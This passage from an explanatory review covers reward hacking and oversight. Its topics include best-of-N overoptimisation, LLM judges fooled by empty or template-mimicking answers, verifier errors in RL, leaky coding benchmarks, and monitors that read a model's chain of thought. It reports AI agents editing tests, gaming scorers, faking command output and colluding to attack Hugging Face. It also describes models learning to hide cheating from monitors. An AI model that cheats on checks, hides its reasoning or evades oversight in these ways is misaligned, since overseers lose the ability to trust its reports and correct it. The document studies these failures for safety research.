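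These tests stopped at N = 32, so they offer limited reassurance. A fault that affects only the top 1 in 10,000 scores changes the result of best-of-100 at most 1% of the time, but can change the result of best-of-10,000 up to 63% of the time. Testing a reward model at one N therefore doesn't test the scores that will decide the outcome at a much larger N.

### A robot with a flawed simulator

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in robots, where a bad choice can injure someone. Their experiments were all in simulation. A model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements proposed N short sequences of actions. A physics simulator served as the judge, predicting the result of each sequence and scoring it for safety and progress. The robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence, and the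 process repeated.

The experiment compared a perfect judge with three flawed ones. One added random errors of around 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects, another made the arm respond too weakly to commands, and the third made it respond too strongly. The robot attempted each of 60 tasks ten times in each condition.

| Selection | Runs completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
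|---|---|---|
| None (N = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, perfect judge | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, flawed judges | 47.0% | 9.1% |

On average, even a flawed judge was better than none. It gave about half of the gain in safe completion that a perfect judge did, but only about a fifth of the reduction in violations.

Results on some tasks got worse as N grew. In the hardest tasks near people, with the judge that made the arm too responsive, violations rose from 10% at N = 30 to 18% at N = 75. When handing over a can of soda, the robot succeeded in five of ten runs at N = 5 but only one of ten at N = 75. The researchers chose these examples because they showed the effect clearly, and with so few runs, chance may explain part of the decline.

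Their analysis of single decisions is better evidence. They discarded every action that the judge predicted would be unsafe and chose the remaining one with the most progress. On the same saved decisions, this rule picked an unsafe action 95 times when it considered five candidates and 161 times when it considered 75. Part of the increase may come from decisions where none of the first five candidates looked safe, because the five-candidate count left those out. Still, a safety filter based on the judge's predictions can't remove an unsafe action that the judge predicts to be safe.

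### High marks for answers with no content

Language models often serve as judges too, and some of their errors are easy to exploit. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that gives the same reply to every instruction. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Replies that contained only arguments for their own excellence won less than 1% of comparisons. A reply that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions won 76.8% after the benchmark's adjustment for length, because GPT-4 mistook part of the reply for the comparison it had to make.

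The researchers then added a string to the reply and improved it by random search, keeping changes that made GPT-4 more likely to prefer the reply. This raised the win rate to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. They ran the search on a different set of instructions, so the cheat did not depend on seeing the benchmark's questions.

Neither of the tested defences worked. When the judge's exact instructions were kept secret and only paraphrases were published, the attack still achieved a win rate of 92.1% with a small Llama 3 judge. A filter for unnatural text missed the reply that had scored 76.8%, because the reply looked no stranger than some ordinary answers.

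Such replies exploit confusion about which text is an instruction. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that judges can fail without such a trick. Their judges had the easier job of saying whether a response to a question matched the correct answer, which they were given. The researchers noticed the problem when a model in training began to answer with little more than phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge accepted as correct.

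They then tested many judges on ten responses with no content, including a blank space, a colon and "Let's solve this problem step by step." The table gives the share of these responses that each judge wrongly accepted across five sets of questions.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for any response and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
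| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with extra examples of empty answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Newer models have replaced these judges, so the rates don't describe current judges. But ordinary validation would not have revealed the weakness, because Qwen2.5 72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did on normal responses.

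The fix in the last row worked best. The researchers took 20,000 worked solutions, cut each to its first sentence, labelled it as incorrect and added it to the judge's 160,000 training examples. The retrained judge agreed with people about as well as before. Most of the improvement over the untrained Qwen model came from training it as a judge, and the extra examples removed most of the remaining failures. However, ten fixed responses are a weak test of a retrained judge, because a new search might find others that fool it, as happened with KataGo.

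Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt also helped, at least in mathematics. Qwen2.5 72B's false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school math problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs to see the question to mark the answer.

Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts was unreliable. It lowered the larger Qwen model's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the smaller one's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Voting corrects random errors, but if a judge accepts an empty answer more than half the time, a majority vote will accept it even more often.

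### Using several judges

A natural remedy is to score each answer with several different reward models and choose the answer whose lowest score is highest, so that one model's mistake isn't enough to get a bad answer chosen. Suppose each of three reward models badly overrates 1 answer in 1,000. If their errors are independent, all three overrate the same answer only once in a billion. But if they share a tenth of their errors, all three overrate at least 1 answer in 10,000, and a best-of-10,000 search has about a 63% chance of including such an answer. In that case, the ensemble lets the operator draw about ten times as many answers as a single reward model would before the problem returns.

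Judges share errors. The same empty responses fooled models from several companies, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which almost every judge gave the same wrong verdict. Ensembles can still help a great deal, as they did against decoys in Soosahabi and Namsani's calculations. For reward models, Gui and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

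Adding more reward models trained on the same comparisons is unlikely to help much, because they will all be affected by the same gaps in the data. Adding judges that use different information should work better, as with the probe and text classifier that Anthropic combined.

### Stopping early and trusting the top score less

If quality peaks at some N, the operator can try to stop there. Yano and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need to know which answers are correct. It fits two normal distributions to the scores as they come in and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. If the other distribution has the wider spread, the method calculates N* and stops once it has drawn that many answers, with a minimum of 32.

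The next table gives their results for four reward models on the problems where reward hacking occurred.

| Reward model | Accuracy at N = 32 | At N = 8,192 | With early stopping and a limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7B | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Skywork, 4B | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| Skywork, 8B | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

Early stopping prevented between 29% and 44% of the loss. Setting N to 32 would have done better on these problems but worse on the others, and the operator doesn't know in advance which are which. Over all problems, early stopping used 21% to 32% fewer samples, hardly changed the accuracy of the Skywork models, and improved the Llama model's by 0.7 percentage points, so it is more useful for reducing computation than for preventing overoptimisation. It also relies on correct answers having the higher mean score, which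 was false in 11% of cases.

An operator with some answers marked right or wrong can use them to choose the limit on N directly. Gui and colleagues used half of their marked answers to decide when to limit N and the other half to test the decision. On the six combinations with bad top scores, this improved accuracy by 9.2 percentage points compared with always choosing the best of 32. Across all 65 combinations, the average gain was only 0.85 points, because most didn't need a limit.

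Instead of drawing fewer answers, the operator can choose at random among the candidates, giving those with higher scores a better chance. On Gui and colleagues' six bad combinations, this did almost as well as limiting N. Khattar and colleagues tried it on their robot with 75 candidates. When the judge made the arm too responsive, the best setting cut violations from 9.5% to 7.2% and raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2%. The improvement was smaller with errors in object positions, and no single setting was best for every kind of error. An operator would therefore need to know how the judge goes wrong to choose the setting, and could then try to correct the judge instead.

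## Training and testing agents against automatic checks

Unlike best-of-N selection, reinforcement learning uses the judge's verdicts to change the model, so errors that earn reward become more common. For coding and mathematics, the judge is often a verifier, an automatic check such as a test suite or an answer key. The model attempts a task several times, the verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

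Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises leap years, and the tests cover 2023, 2024 and 2028. One program applies the full calendar rule. Another only checks whether the year is divisible by 4, so it is wrong for 1900 and 2100. A third answers yes for 2024 and 2028 and no for everything else. All three pass and receive the same reward, but the last two are accepted errors, or hacks. The divisible-by-4 program could be an innocent mistake, but training reinforces it just as much as the program that memorises the tests.

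### When hacks crowd out correct answers

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) divides a model's accepted answers between correct ones and hacks. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which are the hacks.

In their simplest example, the model has only three possible answers: a correct one (G), a hack (H) and one that the verifier rejects (N). It gives each answer a score θ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of the hack, for example, is

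p_H = e^(θ_H) / (e^(θ_G) + e^(θ_H) + e^(θ_N)).

The average reward is the probability of acceptance, p_G + p_H. Training changes the scores in whatever direction raises this fastest. Differentiating shows that θ_G rises at the rate p_G(1 − p_G − p_H) and θ_H at the rate p_H(1 − p_G − p_H). The log-odds of the hack against the correct answer are θ_H − θ_G, so they change at the rate

(p_H − p_G)(1 − p_H − p_G).

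The more common of the two becomes even more common, because the model tries it more often and so earns more reward for it. The second factor is the share of rejected answers. As that share approaches zero, learning slows because nearly every answer earns the same reward.

The table follows these equations for a model that starts with more hacks than correct answers.

| Answers accepted | Correct | Hacks |
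|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 84% | 28% | 56% |
| 95% | 26% | 69% |
| 98.7% | 19% | 80% |
| 99.8% | 10% | 90% |

At first, both kinds of accepted answer replace rejected ones, so correctness rises. Once few rejected answers remain, hacks mainly replace correct answers. A developer who watched only the acceptance rate would see steady improvement. If the model started with 30% correct answers and 20% hacks instead, the last two columns would swap and training would mostly remove the hacks.

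In a real model, the same parameters produce every answer, so reinforcing one answer changes the others too. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which changing the parameters raises the log-probability of each group fastest, and let q be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Moya and colleagues prove that q grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q|s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The second term reflects the reward that existing hacks earn and is never negative. The first term can be positive or negative. It is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour hacks even more. For example, learning to study the tests closely might help a model solve a task, but help it even more to write code tailored to those particular tests.

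Hacks can therefore become more common even when they start out rare. *Countdown-Code* reports that when only 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained hacks, models learned to hack and reinforcement learning then amplified the behavior. Another possible reason is that on tasks too hard for the model, even rare hacks may outnumber correct answers.

### What the training record cannot show

Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee finding the hacks from the training record alone, even if the record includes every prompt, answer, verdict and change to the model. The same verifier could exist in two worlds, one where everything it accepts is correct and one where some of it is wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both worlds, so the model learns the same things and the records are identical. An alarm that detects hacks in the second world therefore goes off just as often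 in the first, where there are none.

Even if we know that some answers are hacks, we can't tell which ones from the record alone. If the correct answers and the hacks swapped labels, the record would stay the same, so a monitor that was right about an answer before the swap would be wrong about it afterwards. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer correct answers. This includes the common practice of penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which limits how much the model changes but doesn't ensure that it improves.

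These proofs cover only methods that get all their information about correctness from the verifier's verdicts, so hacks can still be detected in other ways. Anyone who knows the calendar rule can read the divisible-by-4 program and see that it is wrong. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge can rule out some of the possible worlds. But it has to come from outside the verifier, no matter how many verdicts the verifier gives.

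### Adding independent audits

An audit provides that knowledge by checking independently whether an accepted answer is really correct. The obvious next step is to train the model away from the hacks that auditors find, but because all answers share parameters, this can also suppress correct ones. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would affect how fast acceptance grows. Every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so any probability that the correction takes from hacks then goes to correct answers. The correction is

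u = −λP∇p_A,

where p_A is the probability of the audited hacks, ∇p_A is the direction that raises it fastest, P removes the part of that direction that affects acceptance, and λ sets the strength. It is sure to reduce hacks only if the audits cover every hack the model produces and the correction outweighs the effect of the verifier's rewards. Less complete audits can still work if correcting the hacks they find also reduces the ones they miss.

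The researchers tested this on a small language model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which those two digits were right but the earlier ones were wrong, so the model could hack the verifier by copying the hint. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When training included audits of every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct, and when it included audits of a random quarter of them, 95.2% were correct.

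Auditing a quarter of the answers was probably enough because the task had one obvious and very common hack, and the audits were always right. Rare hacks are harder to find. If a hack makes up 1 in 1,000 accepted answers, it takes about 3,000 random audits to have a 95% chance of finding it once.

### Measuring the damage from lenient verifiers

Developers can also audit the verifier before training begins. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, did this for a task whose true score they could calculate exactly. A model had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked an action by citing features such as the user's role or the tool involved. With ten features and 124,416 possible situations, a program could compute which features determined each decision. The true score rewarded explanations for citing those features and penalised them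 for citing others.

The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against flawed versions of this check. The model's true score before training was 0.731. Two figures in the last column come from two separate runs.

| Check used in training | Flaw | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Doesn't penalise irrelevant features | 0.667, 0.639 |
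| Recall only | Doesn't penalise irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Decision only | Ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Random errors | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Outdated policy | Is missing one rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model judge | Misreads some explanations | 0.865 |

The sufficiency check tests whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, and the recall check measures how many of the relevant features the explanation includes. The model learned to pad its explanations when trained against either check. In one example from late in the sufficiency runs, it cited eight features when only three mattered. In the first of those runs, the trained model scored 0.940 on the sufficiency check for new policies, although its true score had fallen to 0.667.

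The decision-only check failed for another reason. The training method compares several answers to the same prompt, and nearly all of them soon got full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

Random errors did about as much damage as the sufficiency check, so the case against lenient checks depends on comparing damage for the same amount of misranking that reached the model. On that basis, the researchers estimate that a lenient check did 2.3 times as much damage as a harsh one. When they repeated the experiment with different software, lenient checks again did more damage relative to misranking. But the sufficiency check lowered the true score by only 0.017 to 0.096 compared with exact training, down from 0.218 in the first experiment, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

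Before training, the researchers had given each check pairs of prepared explanations and counted how often it ranked the worse one higher. The decision-only check did so 50% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 21% for the sufficiency check and only 4% for the outdated policy, which turned out to be harmless. Most developers can't calculate the true score exactly, but they can run a similar test on a small set of answers whose quality they know.

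### Leaky coding tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which a model fixes bugs from real software projects, and each fix is checked with the project's own tests. The June 2026 version of *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used a language model to try to write wrong fixes that would pass these tests. In a sample of 49 tasks, it found 14 whose tests accepted a wrong fix. Arunkumar and colleagues cite this result as a finding that 28.5% of the benchmark's tasks accept an incorrect fix.

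Rajan has since corrected this to 22.4%, because the supposedly wrong fixes for three of the 14 tasks behaved like the official one. The rate also depends on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, found hacks for 28 of the tasks when it could see part of the official fix, and for 32% of tasks when it couldn't. The sample came from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so none of these figures describes the whole benchmark well.

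Tests that a determined attacker can beat may still catch most ordinary errors. Rajan's later audits covered both deliberate attacks and code that models wrote when nobody told them to cheat.

| Tasks or code examined | What Rajan counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2, attacked | Tasks with a hack | 23 of 100 |
| DeepSWE 1.1, attacked | Tasks with a hack | 9 of 112 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1, attacked | Tasks with a hack | 2 of 62 |
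| DeepSWE 1.1, top models' passing code | Wrong fixes | 12 of 1,344 |
| SWE-smith training data, rewarded code | Wrong fixes | 324 of 5,016 |
| Open-SWE-Traces training data, rewarded code | Wrong fixes | 9 of 384 |

On DeepSWE, 8% of tasks had a hack, but only 0.9% of the passing code that Rajan checked was wrong. In the SWE-smith data, that rate was 6.5%. In one deliberate attack, the task was to add a security option that rejects untrusted arguments, but the accepted code rejected only the two arguments used in the tests. All these counts are minimums. They probably also contain some errors, because language models made the final judgement that each piece of code was wrong.

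Some test environments also reveal the answer. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run in which developers made 305 fixes to 114 collections of environments. One environment included the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the official solution in the project's version history.

Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor hid the version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the model had been unable to solve any task whose fix it looked up, the score would have fallen to about 32%. The model could evidently solve most of those tasks itself, but the original score didn't show that.

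The effects of rewarding hacks may extend beyond coding. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to hack its coding environments also became more likely to sabotage work and to pretend to share their developers' aims. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) followed up on this outside a company's own training systems. The title of their report, Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, suggests they found only part of the effect.

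### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

Measuring how often a model cheats is hard when a passing program could be either an honest solution or a hack. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) solved this by changing the tests so that they contradict the written task. In some tasks they changed one expected result, and in others they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They instructed the model to follow the written task, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so any pass meant that the model had broken its instructions.

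GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On shorter programming puzzles with one changed result, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, counted how many times the test had called it, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

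The contradictory tests are better evidence of cheating than the tests with one changed result. A model might take a single changed result as a more precise statement of what the user wants, but no reasonable program gives two different answers to the same question. Even when tests contradict each other, a model that edits an obviously wrong one could be making a misguided attempt to help. Claude models mostly cheated by editing tests, while GPT-5 used a wider range of tricks.

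In July 2026, AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that models also cheat when the testers haven't set a trap. AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal by going outside the task or breaking its rules, whether or not the model means to deceive. It found cheating in all its capability evaluations and analysed the cybersecurity ones in detail. Every model in that analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that weren't part of the task and probed the scoring software for answers.

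Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but AISI saw no clear trend. The difference suggests that the details of a model's training matter as well as its capability. When asked afterwards, the models didn't always admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

The most serious case began when AISI mistakenly set up an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. It set off a security alert but did no damage.

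### The Hugging Face incident

That same month, OpenAI agents took a similar approach on a much larger scale. OpenAI was testing models, including one it never intended to release, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness couldn't be used to get the flag.

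The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared internal service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and the attackers gained access to some of its private systems. The benchmark included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

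Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, hoping to find records of other runs. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, but also says that many continued the attack after finding the correct flag. That fits METR's explanation better, because agents that already had the flag had little reason to keep looking for solutions.

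OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag. The agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone, and the break-in didn't improve their scores.

METR's account has some gaps. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, couldn't run the main model and had to rely on AI to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigators could examine. But they had access to the agents' messages and written reasoning, which are much better evidence of the motive than the attack alone.

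The behaviour had already appeared during training. In May, according to a technical report from OpenAI, the company accidentally gave agents tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach, and one agent left a note asking others for a missing file. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code. Training reinforced this searching, which OpenAI thinks may have made the later behaviour more likely. A check that covers only the final answer gives the same reward to an agent that solves the task and one that finds the answer in a hidden file.

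### Which fixes help

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read but not edit the tests avoided most of that loss. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing tests, but it didn't stop models from writing code for particular tests.

Hiding the tests protects training less. Training can still reward code that passes a hidden test for the wrong reason, and over many attempts the model can learn what the test misses. Developers also have to keep the test hidden from agents that look for it. The ExploitGym agents tried hard to learn about a check they couldn't see.

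Better tests address the problem more directly, but they are hard to write. Rajan used a language model to write tests that would block known hacks. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the official fix. In an earlier run, which didn't check the tests this way, a language model judge rated seven of eight tasks as repaired by the new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan now requires each new test to accept the official fix and reject the hack. This produced working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data.

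New tests block only the hacks someone has already found, so developers still need audits to find others. An auditor of agents also needs records that the agents can't alter. In at least 96 of the transcripts METR examined (about 7%), agents faked the output of some of their own commands. They were mostly testing, on a small scale, a way to fool the scorer, but the same method could mislead an auditor who relied on the transcript.

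The simplest fix is to give a model an acceptable way to stop. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by flagging it for a person to look at, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%. The rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Clearer instructions also helped, though unevenly. On the programming puzzles with contradictory tests, telling models to stop if a test was wrong cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, similar instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

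OpenAI has said it will extend its use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. But a model could also earn this reward by giving up on tasks that are hard but solvable. A verifier can confirm a solution by running it, but usually has no quick way to confirm that none exists. For example, nobody knew how many of ExploitGym's 198 unsolved tasks were impossible.

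Developers can avoid this difficulty by breaking some tasks on purpose, as Zhong and colleagues did, and mixing them with tasks they know a model can solve. They can then reward the model for stopping on broken tasks and penalise it for stopping on solvable ones. The deliberately broken tasks would have to resemble those developers break by accident, or the model might learn to recognise only the deliberate ones.

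## Monitors that read a model's reasoning

METR's investigators could work out why the agents attacked Hugging Face largely because the agents had written down their reasoning. Most leading models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before they act or answer. A developer can have another model read it and look for cheating that a check on the final answer would miss. A judge that watches a model's actions or reasoning for misbehaviour is called a monitor.

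In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used a weaker model to monitor a stronger one as it learned to solve coding tasks. The stronger model sometimes learned to cheat by exploiting flaws in the tests. The monitor was better at catching this when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. But when the researchers also rewarded the stronger model for satisfying the monitor, it learned to keep cheating while revealing less in its reasoning.

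### Why a weaker judge can keep up

Suppose a model submits 500 lines of code that pass every test but don't do what the user asked. A monitor that sees only the code may have to understand it nearly as well as the model that wrote it to notice the problem. A much weaker monitor can catch it by reading the model's reasoning, if that reasoning includes the words "Let's hack". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, reports that misbehaving models often write statements like this.

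Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, make this more precise. They assume that whether a model cheated depends only on the prompt and the output. A judge of unlimited ability could then detect cheating from these alone, so the reasoning would help only judges too weak to do that.

The paper also limits how much the reasoning can help a monitor that hasn't seen the output. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and Y the answer to the question "did it cheat?". Compared with the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt, the best one that also reads the reasoning gains at most

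√(2 I(Y; Z | X))

in accuracy, where I(Y; Z | X) is the information that the reasoning gives about cheating beyond what the prompt already gives. If this is 0.005 nats (about 0.007 bits), the gain can't exceed 10 percentage points, however good the monitor is.

Real monitors do worse than the best possible one for two reasons. They may incorrectly predict what output the reasoning will lead to, which the researchers call the information gap. They may also fail to detect cheating even when they predict the output correctly, which is called elicitation error. A copy of the monitored model would have no information gap, but it could still make elicitation errors.

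This kind of monitoring depends on the model writing down something relevant. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why it might. The first is necessity. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. While the model produces a token, information can only move up the stack, and it can return to the bottom only as a written token. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the stack can perform in one pass must therefore go through the text. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to think in writing even when they don't have to. Training could remove this tendency more easily than it could remove the need to write out long calculations.

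### Adding the verdict to the reward

Anwar and colleagues ran an experiment modelled on OpenAI's. A model wrote short Python programs and earned reward if they passed two visible tests. A third, hidden test showed whether a program was a general solution or only fitted the visible tests. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a few examples of cheating so that it would try both kinds of program. A monitor read the prompt and the model's reasoning, and the model earned extra reward when the monitor classified it as not cheating. The model and the monitor were both 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, so the experiment tests the effect of training against a monitor but not whether a weak model can monitor a strong one.

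For about 400 training steps, the model cheated less. Then it learned to write reasoning that the monitor failed to flag, and it went back to cheating. An invented example shows why cheating is likely to fall first and then return. Suppose the model earns one point for passing the visible tests and one point for avoiding a flag.

| Behaviour | Passes the visible tests | Avoids a flag | Average reward |
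|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 40% | 97% | 1.37 |
| Cheating, with the plan written down | 95% | 10% | 1.05 |
| Cheating, with innocent-looking reasoning | 95% | 97% | 1.92 |

At first, the model writes down its plan nearly every time it cheats, so honest attempts earn more reward and training favours them. But when the model happens to cheat without writing down the plan, that attempt earns the most reward. The monitor treats honest attempts and hidden cheating (the first and third rows) alike, so its verdict does not steer training towards honesty. When a judge's verdict contributes to the reward, training can reward the model for exploiting the judge's mistakes.

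*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) examines a model from one of these runs, chosen because it often cheated and hid it. The model cheated on 86.3% of tasks. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the answers that cheated and 2.9% of the other answers. About 75% of flagged answers were therefore cheating, compared with 86% of all answers, so a flag was slight evidence that the model had not cheated.

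### Cheating that never reaches the page

A model's reasoning can become uninformative even when the monitor is kept out of the reward. Anwar and colleagues also trained a model on hard mathematics problems, using a faulty answer check that accepted any negative number. Without a monitor in the reward, the model learned to write genuine-looking working with correct intermediate steps, then give an answer that exploited the fault. The monitor's accuracy fell sharply. Adding its verdict to the reward led the model to hide the exploit even more.

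Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained two copies of each model on the same prompts, one with a correct reward and one with a reward for something the prompt didn't ask for. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the faulty reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model compared two equally good answers, and the faulty reward was higher if it preferred the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, the model wrote programs, and it earned the faulty reward only if they passed some tests and failed others.

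The models trained on faulty rewards cheated 87% of the time on average, but the monitor flagged only 18% of the cheating. On the first task, models reasoned carefully about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times the limit. On the coding task, the reasoning sometimes shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Replacing the monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, with the newer GPT-5.6 Luna helped a little on these two tasks. It didn't help with the bias towards Gemini, because the reasoning rarely mentioned that bias.

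These rewards are more perverse than most that developers set by mistake, since developers seldom reward a model for writing bugs. But when the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt, so that the reward no longer contradicted it, the monitor did no better on average. A more important limitation is that a model doesn't need to think in writing to ramble or to favour one company's answers. The results show that a monitor can rely little on a model's propensity to write down reasoning it doesn't need to, but they don't cover cheating that requires a long plan.

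Yan and Hewitt scored their monitors with a measure that Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability*, first released in December 2025. Roughly, it multiplies the share of cheating that the monitor catches by the share of honest behaviour that it leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero, and one that flags at random half the time scores about 0.25. Yan and Hewitt's monitors averaged 0.13. Such evaluations, including OpenAI's, usually put a cue in the prompt that tempts the model to misbehave. Yan and Hewitt point out that the model's reasoning often mentions the cue, so a monitor can succeed just by matching the reasoning to the cue, and a good score may not carry over to habits learned in training.

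### Testing finished models instead

A developer can also use the monitor only after training, to decide which models to keep. The 2025 essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses an example to explain how this differs from training against the monitor. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas would produce an aligned model, one that behaves as intended for the right reasons. A detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but small changes to a misaligned model are enough to get that model past the detector.

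According to the essay, penalising models for failing the test during training would probably teach misaligned models to pass without making them aligned, so the chance of alignment would stay at about 10%. If the developer instead tests each finished model, discards failures and starts again with another idea, 9% of all models are aligned and pass, and another 9% are misaligned and pass, so half of the models that pass are aligned. The developer has to train between five and six models on average to get one that passes.

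Discarding models still puts some pressure on the detector. In the example, 18% of models pass, so keeping the first one that passes makes every kind of passing model 1/0.18, or about 5.6, times as common among kept models as among all models. Misaligned models that pass go from 9% of all models to 50% of those kept. This selection amounts to log₂ 5.6, or about 2.5 bits, however many models the developer discards, because each new attempt does not depend on the earlier results.

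More information leaks when developers use the verdicts to decide what to try next. Each pass or fail can then leak up to one bit, so t verdicts can make a rare failure up to 2^t times as likely. In the worst case, ten verdicts could turn a 1-in-a-million failure into about a 1-in-1,000 one. If developers also read the flagged passages and use them to adjust the next run, each verdict can leak much more than one bit. Korbak and colleagues warn of a similar "evolutionary pressure" when developers use a monitor to find and fix leaky tests across many training runs.

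Training against the monitor leaks far more information. In Anwar and colleagues' coding experiment, the model trained for 1,500 steps, each with at least one group of 16 attempts at the same prompt, so the monitor gave at least 24,000 verdicts. Each verdict applied to a particular piece of reasoning, which training then made more or less likely.

Discarding models has limits too. Commenters on the essay objected that training ideas probably succeed or fail together. If none of them works, every model that passes is a misaligned one that the detector missed. The essay concedes that the numbers may also be much worse than in its example. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

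### Training models to reveal more

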